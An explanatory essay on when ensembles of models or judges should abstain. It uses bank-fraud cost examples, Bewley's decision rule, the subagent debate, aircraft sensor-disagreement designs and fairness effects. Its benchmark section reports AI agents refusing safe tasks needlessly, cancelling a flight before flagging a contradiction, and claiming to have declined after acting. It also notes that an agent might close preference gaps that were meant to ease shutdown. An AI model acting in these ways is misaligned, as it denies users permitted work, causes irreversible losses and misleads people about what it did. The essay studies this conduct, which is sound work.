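How much this harms a system that abstains depends on how informative the first split was. On these programs, a split was only a weak warning, since the panel was wrong on 9% of the programs it first split on and 7% of those it first agreed on. A four-to-three vote was a better warning. Across all 600 programs in the first round, the majority was wrong on 35% of the four-to-three votes and 15% of the others. But most of the programs with four-to-three votes dropped out of the later analysis because at least one judge's response was unreadable.

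A smaller test on maths problems shows the harm more clearly. Before the debate, the judges were unanimous on about 104 of 141 problems and wrong on one of those. After one round, they were unanimous on about 137 and wrong on seven. If a system answered only when the judges were unanimous, its error rate would therefore have risen from 1% to 5%.

### Certifying shared errors without labels

Contradictions reveal some false agreements even when nobody knows which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues ask each member about pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is below 72" and "61 is above 72". A member that accepts both has accepted a falsehood, and if two members accept both, they share that error. The share of pairs on which this happens, which Gorbett and colleagues call the consistency floor, is therefore a minimum for the false-agreement rate.

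Suppose two members judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, they both also accept the true claim. False agreement is then 10%, and the floor is 6%. The check misses the other 4 errors. If both members accept "above" and reject "below", for example, their answers are consistent, and no one can tell them from a correct verdict without knowing the truth.

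When Gorbett and colleagues used the models' own outputs, the floor accounted for 71% to 98% of false agreement, depending on the dataset. Much of that came from the models' tendency to say yes to everything. After they corrected for it, the range was 30% to 78%. For probes trained on both claims of each pair, the range was 5% to 77%.

A low floor is therefore not reassuring, because training a member to be consistent pushes the floor towards zero even if the member still accepts many false claims. Gorbett and colleagues also proved that unlabelled verdicts can't yield a higher floor without further assumptions, and that the only ceiling such verdicts provide is the rate at which both members accept the same claim. That rate is usually far too high to be useful. The check also needs pairs of claims that can't both be true. If a bank asked whether "the customer made this payment" and "the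 customer's phone made this payment", both could be true, so accepting both wouldn't reveal an error.

### Ranking the agreed cases

The floor shows that shared errors exist, but a reviewer also needs to know which agreed claims to check. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on both models' activations to find false claims among those that both probes had accepted. With mass-mean probes, the detector's AUROC was 82% on data similar to its training data. On datasets not used in training, detectors averaged 64% to 66%, and some did worse than chance.

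A simpler score transferred better because it needed no training on shared errors. It ranks agreed claims by how close the less certain probe came to rejecting them. Its AUROC was 71% with mass-mean probes and 77% with logistic ones. When reviewers checked the 10% of agreed claims that came closest to being rejected, about 23% were false, compared with 10% in a random selection. Checking that 10% would catch somewhat under a quarter of the shared errors.

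Combining the two models' activations didn't improve this detection, and a detector that used only the better model slightly outperformed the joint one. Ranking the claims with more accurate truth probes worked best, with an AUROC of 90%, so a team that can afford a better model may gain more from using it than from analysing the agreement between two weaker ones.

### Remedies

Varied training is the most common recommendation, but the evidence for it is mixed. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the number of effective votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93. The three most correlated pairs in the full panel each combined judges from different families. In Chen's experiments, a vote of three models was on average less accurate than its best member, by 10 percentage points on a hard test, because weaker models outvoted a stronger one. When the models were about equally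 accurate, a vote of three different ones beat a vote of three samples from the best one by about 2.7 points. Variety seems to help if it doesn't reduce accuracy. The bank should measure F on its own labelled frauds and choose the pair with the lowest value, rather than rely on brand names or on correlation alone.

Using different evidence has a stronger rationale, because it can correct errors that come from what the members were given. Kota could have had each model run its own search but didn't test this. Shu tested an independent source by running each program on a fifth of its test cases and replacing one judge's vote with the result. This corrected the verdict on two programs and made no correct verdict wrong, but the average gain was only 0.4 percentage points and could have been due to chance. For a suspicious payment, the equivalent check would be a phone call to the customer.

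Asking the same question differently is a weaker substitute. When Ding shuffled the answer options, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content in every ordering on only 56% of questions, so some of its apparent confidence came from the position of the options. Shuffling can expose this kind of agreement within one model, but it may do little about errors that models share. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels left Kohli's panel at about 2.2 effective votes, and asking the judges to reason step by step reduced this to 1.9.

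Voting before discussion adds almost no work. The system can store the separate first votes and use them to decide when to abstain or call for a check, even if the members go on to debate. In Shu's experiment, the test result could change the verdict only when the vote was four to three, and after one round of debate it no longer changed any verdicts. A second look without debate also removed most of the disagreement, so it needs care too. Storing the first votes preserves any warning they contain, but it does nothing about errors that were unanimous from the start.

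Auditing unanimous cases is the only one of these remedies that looks for such errors directly. If analysts check 300 randomly chosen unanimous decisions and find no mistakes, a Clopper-Pearson bound with a δ of 0.1 limits the error rate to about 0.8%. That would be informative for Kohli's panel, whose unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time, but nearly useless for a bank in which one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. If 2.9% of frauds are approved by both models, those frauds make up only about 3 in every 100,000 payments, and analysts checking at random would need to review about 35,000 approvals to find one.

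Payments with narrow margins or large sums are better ones to audit, but an audit of selected cases can't by itself give the overall error rate. The bank can instead take the frauds that customers report and count how many of them every model had approved, which estimates F directly from a few hundred cases. This count leaves out frauds that customers never notice, and if those also look most like ordinary payments, the true rate is higher.

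## What happens after the system declines, and when declining does harm

A bank that holds a payment still affects the customer, who may miss a rent deadline or gain time to stop a thief. Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every abstention, but the harm from holding a payment usually depends on whether the payment is legitimate.

### Different defaults for one payment

Suppose approving a fraudulent payment loses the bank $500, and blocking an honest one costs it $100 in fees and goodwill. Let p be the members' average estimate of the chance of fraud. A bank that acts on this average approves when 500p is less than 100(1 − p), which means when p is below about 17%, and otherwise blocks. It could also use one of these defaults:

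- Delay the payment for a day, then release it unless the customer objects. The delay costs $10 if the payment is honest. Customers stop 60% of frauds in time, so a fraud costs $200 on average. The expected cost is 10(1 − p) + 200p, or 10 + 190p.
- Ask an analyst, whose time costs $10 and who decides wrongly in 10% of cases. The expected cost is 10 + 0.1 × [500p + 100(1 − p)], or 20 + 40p.

| Chance of fraud | Approve | Block | Delay | Ask an analyst | Cheapest |
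|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10 | $98 | $14 | $21 | Approve |
| 5% | $25 | $95 | $20 | $22 | Delay |
| 20% | $100 | $80 | $48 | $28 | Ask |
| 50% | $250 | $50 | $105 | $40 | Ask |
| 80% | $400 | $20 | $162 | $52 | Block |

Delaying is better than acting on the average when p is between about 3% and 31%, and asking an analyst is better when p is between about 4% and 57%.

Some systems block whatever they can't decide. If the average of the members' estimates is accurate, blocking by default never beats acting on that average, because a bank that acts on it already blocks whenever blocking is cheaper than approving. Blocking by default can help when the average is too low. If three members put the chance of fraud at 2%, 2% and 26%, the average is 10% and a bank acting on it approves. But if the 26% estimate is right, approving costs $130 on average and blocking costs $74.

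For the held payment with an average of 50%, asking an analyst saves only $10 compared with blocking. If the bank's software instead releases undecided payments, abstaining costs $250. When an honest customer needs the money today, a day's delay does as much damage as a block. Delaying also lets some frauds through, so for urgent payments it is always worse than blocking.

### Bewley's rule

These calculations rely on a single probability. The economist Truman Bewley proposed a rule for people who don't have one. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, a paper that first circulated in 1986, drops the usual assumption that a person can rank any two options. Under the remaining assumptions, a set Π of probability distributions represents the person's preferences, and the person prefers x to y if and only if

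E_π[x] > E_π[y] for every π in Π

A person prefers x to another option only if x has the higher expected value under every acceptable probability. This leaves many pairs of options unranked, so Bewley adds an inertia assumption, under which the person keeps the status quo unless they prefer the alternative.

Suppose the bank accepts every probability of fraud from 0.1 to 0.9, the range of its members' estimates, and the payment is instant, so the bank must either approve or block it. At 0.1, approving is cheaper ($50 against $90). At 0.9, blocking is cheaper ($10 against $450). Neither option is cheaper across the whole range, so with the same evidence and costs, a bank that normally lets payments through approves this one, and a bank that normally stops them blocks it.

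This dependence on the status quo is the main objection to the rule, and adding an option, such as asking an analyst, only partly removes it. The bank that normally approves will ask the analyst, because asking is cheaper than approving at every probability in the range. The bank that normally blocks will keep blocking, because blocking is cheaper than asking if the probability is 0.9.

Bewley concedes that it isn't obvious what the status quo is, and offers three versions of the inertia assumption. In each, the status quo is roughly what the person had already planned to do, which need not be inaction. This doesn't settle what the status quo is in the bank's case, because the customer planned for the money to arrive, while the bank may have planned to stop anything suspicious.

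Bewley also states that inertia is consistent with rationality but doesn't follow from it. In practice, inertia protects against exploitation. A person who chose arbitrarily between unranked options might pay a little to swap A for B, then B for C, then C for A, and end up with A again and less money.

One alternative, which Bewley credits to Gilboa and Schmeidler, is to choose the option with the best worst case. For the instant payment, the worst expected cost is $450 for approving and $90 for blocking, so the bank blocks the payment regardless of its default. However, the choice then depends entirely on the most pessimistic estimate for each option.

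Bewley's rule accounts for the losses from abstaining, which Tanwisuth's stability test ignores. If approving and blocking both have lower expected losses than the default under every acceptable probability, Bewley's rule lets the bank leave the default, but it doesn't determine which action to choose.

### Members with vetoes

Similar behaviour appears when members have fixed goals and each can veto a change. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the alignment researcher John Wentworth describes an agent that won't swap a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one, or the reverse. An indifferent agent would accept either swap if it cost nothing, so this agent isn't indifferent. No single utility function, which scores each option, can describe it.

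A committee of two is choosing pizza toppings, and any change needs both votes. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. Both approve a move from plain cheese to either topping, or from one topping to both, but one of them vetoes any swap between the two single toppings. Wentworth argues that a committee with vetoes can represent any preferences that don't run in a circle, and that a finite committee is enough if the number of options is finite. Such a committee may seem stubborn, but nobody can drain its money through a cycle of trades.

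Wentworth later retracted part of this argument. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that a committee with vetoes often misses gains that all its members want. In their example, John and David share a pizza and score the toppings differently:

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| David | 1 | 3 | 2 |

John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni, but both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Suppose that half the time they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and the other half they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. With vetoes, they keep what they have, and John's score averages 1.5 and David's averages 2. If both agree in advance to give up these vetoes, John's average rises to 2 and David's to 2.5.

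The deal needs adjusting when one kind of offer is more common. If David's kind comes up three times as often as John's, a full waiver would lower David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. If David gives up the veto only a third of the time, they have anchovy as often as before, some mushroom pizzas become pepperoni ones, and each man gains 0.25 on average.

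A bank could do much the same with its safety and service experts. It could decide in advance that the safety expert prevails on large transfers to new recipients and the service expert prevails on small ones, instead of holding every payment the two disagree about. Each expert would lose some cases but might still rate this arrangement above a queue of held payments.

Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as an intuitive sketch and list several weaknesses. The members need similar beliefs about which offers will come, or they may not find terms that suit both. They also ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign the contract, which is odd unless a designer sets the terms for them. As a less drastic remedy, a committee that foresees both swaps can approve them together, moving from mushroom to pepperoni, and keep its vetoes for everything else.

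The dispute matters for designers who want to rely on an agent's reluctance to act. Elliott Thornley had proposed using gaps in an agent's preferences to make the agent easier to shut down. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, an agent may have a reason to close those gaps, and its designers would need to prevent that.

### How one member can force abstention

Vetoes also give a faulty or hostile member a lot of power. Suppose each expert wrongly objects to 2% of honest payments, independently of the others. A bank that requires unanimity holds 6% of honest payments with three experts, 18% with ten and 64% with fifty. An expert that objects to everything stops every payment, just as a hostile model can block every output in consensus sampling when s is 1.

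Bewley's rule has a similar weakness, because each extra acceptable probability can only make it harder to leave the status quo.

Letting a payment through when only one of the ten experts objects reduces the share of honest payments held from 18% to 1.6%. It also lets a fraud through when only one expert flags it. A bank can limit this loss by having a single objection trigger a quick check, such as a text message to the customer, and holding the payment only when two or more experts object.

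### Two aircraft systems with different defaults

Aircraft designers have long had to decide what a system should do when its sensors disagree. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, describes Air France flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The Airbus A330 had three systems for measuring airspeed, and its flight control computers normally used the middle value. If one value differed too much from the other two, the computers dropped it and averaged the remaining two. If those also differed too much, the computers rejected both. The autopilot needed at least two consistent readings.

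While the aircraft was cruising over the Atlantic, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings lose lift. The captain was resting, so control passed to two copilots who had no training in flying this aircraft by hand at high altitude. One of them pulled the nose up sharply, and the aircraft left its safe operating range in under a minute. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the readings failed, killing all 228 people on board.

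The captain's display was wrong for only 29 seconds and the copilot's for at most 61, so the handover did lasting harm even though the disagreement that caused it was brief.

The crew also got little help understanding why they had control. No message clearly indicated that the airspeeds were inconsistent. The bars that guide a pilot's steering disappeared and came back several times, which may have made the crew's actions seem right. A stall warning sounded for 54 seconds without either pilot mentioning it. By design, the system treats its angle readings as invalid when the measured speeds drop below 60 knots, which silences the warning even if the danger hasn't passed.

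BEA attributes the accident to a chain of events that included the pilots' inputs and gaps in training, so disconnecting was not the sole cause. But the design assumed that a surprised crew would stabilise the aircraft and quickly find the right procedure. In 17 similar incidents BEA reviewed, crews rarely used that procedure.

On the revised Boeing 737 MAX, the MCAS software turns off when its sensors disagree. MCAS moves the tail to push the nose down when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air is high. The original version relied on one angle sensor at a time, and false readings activated it before two crashes that killed 346 people. The new version, which the US aviation regulator reviewed before letting the aircraft fly again (FAA, 2020), compares two sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS and the related speed trim function stay off for the rest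 of the flight. A light comes on, but the crew doesn't have to do anything.

A single bad sensor can thus force MCAS to abstain, which is acceptable because the consequences are mild. MCAS operates only when a pilot is already flying by hand, so nobody has to take over. Without it, the controls feel lighter than regulations allow in a few situations outside normal flight, such as the approach to a stall. The FAA required that safety after such a failure not depend on how quickly the crew reacts, the way it did on flight 447.

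The revised software also treats a known fault differently from a disagreement. If the electronics detect that one sensor's circuit has failed, MCAS continues with the other sensor. If the two readings disagree and no fault has been detected, MCAS can't determine which one is wrong. When MCAS is using only one sensor, a later error in that sensor would cause no disagreement, so the design also limits each activation to a small movement of the tail.

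An autopilot can't use this default, because somebody has to fly the aircraft. When a system has no such default, the people who take over need to know what failed, which readings they can still trust, and what to do in the first few seconds.

### Stopping halfway

AI agents that book travel or move money face the same problem when they stop partway through a task. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in July, tests whether agents stop before they do something consequential. It has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In each pair, one version is safe to carry out. The other differs in a single detail that gives the agent a reason to stop, such as a missing instruction, a broken tool or two contradictory records. The agent passes a pair only if it completes the safe version and declines the other. Agents that always act or always refuse score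 zero, and an agent that chooses at random can't average more than 25%.

To pass a should-stop task that would change something, an agent must both leave the critical action undone and state that it is declining or needs clarification. A program checks the record of actions, and a language model judges the final message. The 17 models tested were current in spring 2026, and newer ones have since overtaken them:

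| Model | Safe tasks completed | Should-stop tasks declined | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The top two models have almost the same overall score but different faults. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped more often when it should have, but failed 23.5% of the safe tasks, compared with 9.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those failures include both needless stops and tasks that an agent attempted and got wrong, so the failure rates are only an upper limit on needless stopping.

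Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight kinds of reason to stop. On average, models got both versions right in only 28% of the pairs with conflicting evidence, compared with 67% of the pairs where the agent lacked a necessary tool. When the reason to stop emerged during the task, 74% of failures came after the agent had received a tool result containing it. Models refused about as often when a task only required a report as when it would change something.

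In one task, the user asked the agent to cancel and rebook a flight, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before they flagged the contradiction, so the user lost a ticket they would have kept if the models had stopped at the start. In 2.6% of all should-stop runs, the agent took the critical action and then reported that it had declined, which could lead a user to believe that nothing had changed.

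Each irreversible step changes the outcome of declining, and with it the best decision. Suppose the old ticket is worth $300 to the user and a suitable new one $350. Before cancelling, the agent risks $300 to gain $50, so it should go ahead only if the chance of rebooking is above about 86%. After cancelling, the user has no ticket to lose, so trying to rebook is worthwhile even at 50%. An agent that still applied the 86% cut-off would give up at that point and leave the user without a ticket.

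Agents should therefore look for conflicts before the first step they can't undo. In the example, the agent would find the new seat, and reserve it if possible, before cancelling the old one. Liu and colleagues describe a related proposal by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, in which a checkpoint blocks an action when the instructions, the evidence or the agent's authority are incomplete. The agent then asks for clarification, makes a limited check or hands the task over.

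### Overloaded reviewers

Handing cases to people works only while they have time to review them. Suppose a bank handles 10,000 payments a day and its analysts can review 400. They keep up if the system abstains on 4% of payments. At 5%, the queue grows by 100 a day, and after ten days it holds two and a half days of work. Every payment sent to an analyst is then also delayed, with whatever harm the delay causes.

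Analysts who hurry to clear the queue will probably make more mistakes. If their error rate doubles to 20%, the expected cost of asking rises from 20 + 40p to 30 + 80p. For the payment with a 50% chance of fraud, asking would then cost $70, while blocking it costs $50.

When time is limited, the bank should review the payments where a review saves the most money, which aren't necessarily the most uncertain ones. At the normal error rate, a review saves $52 when the chance of fraud is 20%, but only $10 when it is 50%, because at 50% blocking the payment is already fairly cheap.

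Abstentions also tend to come in clusters. If the feed of delivery addresses fails, the system may hold thousands of payments at once, much as one patch of ice crystals affected several airspeed probes at the same time. A bank needs a plan for this, such as a second default action to use when the queue is full.

Making abstentions rare doesn't fully solve the problem. Research that BEA reviewed links missed alarms to unreliable warnings but also to rare ones, and heavy workload makes people more likely to miss them. An analyst who sees one odd case a month may be as badly prepared for it as one who sees hundreds a day. Regular practice on known cases would help analysts handle the rare ones.

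### Who has to wait

Abstention can also make a system less fair. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested abstention on low-confidence cases in five image and text datasets. It raised average accuracy but could widen the gaps between groups, and accuracy fell for some groups.

This happens when a model is confidently wrong about one group. Suppose a fraud model has learned to distrust transfers abroad, and 100 of the bank's 1,100 customers regularly send money to family overseas:

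| Customers | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Unsure and right | Unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send money overseas | 10 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Everyone else | 800 | 20 | 130 | 50 |

If the system abstains whenever it is unsure, its overall accuracy on the cases it decides rises from 88% to 93%. For customers who send money overseas, accuracy falls from 40% to 20%, because the system was unsure about most of the decisions it got right for them. It also holds half of their payments, compared with 18% of everyone else's.

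Jones and colleagues found that abstention helped every group when they had first trained the models to be about equally accurate across groups. Cooper and colleagues later found that abstaining on disagreement lowered errors in every group but narrowed the gap between groups on only one of three datasets.

When a system abstains more often for one group, the harm to that group depends on what happens next. If quick, accurate reviewers take over, its members may even be better off. If the payment is instead delayed for a week, they bear most of the harm from the model's weakness, and the delay hurts a customer with no savings more than a wealthy one. A bank should therefore record, for each group, how often it holds payments, how long customers wait and how often the final decision is wrong.
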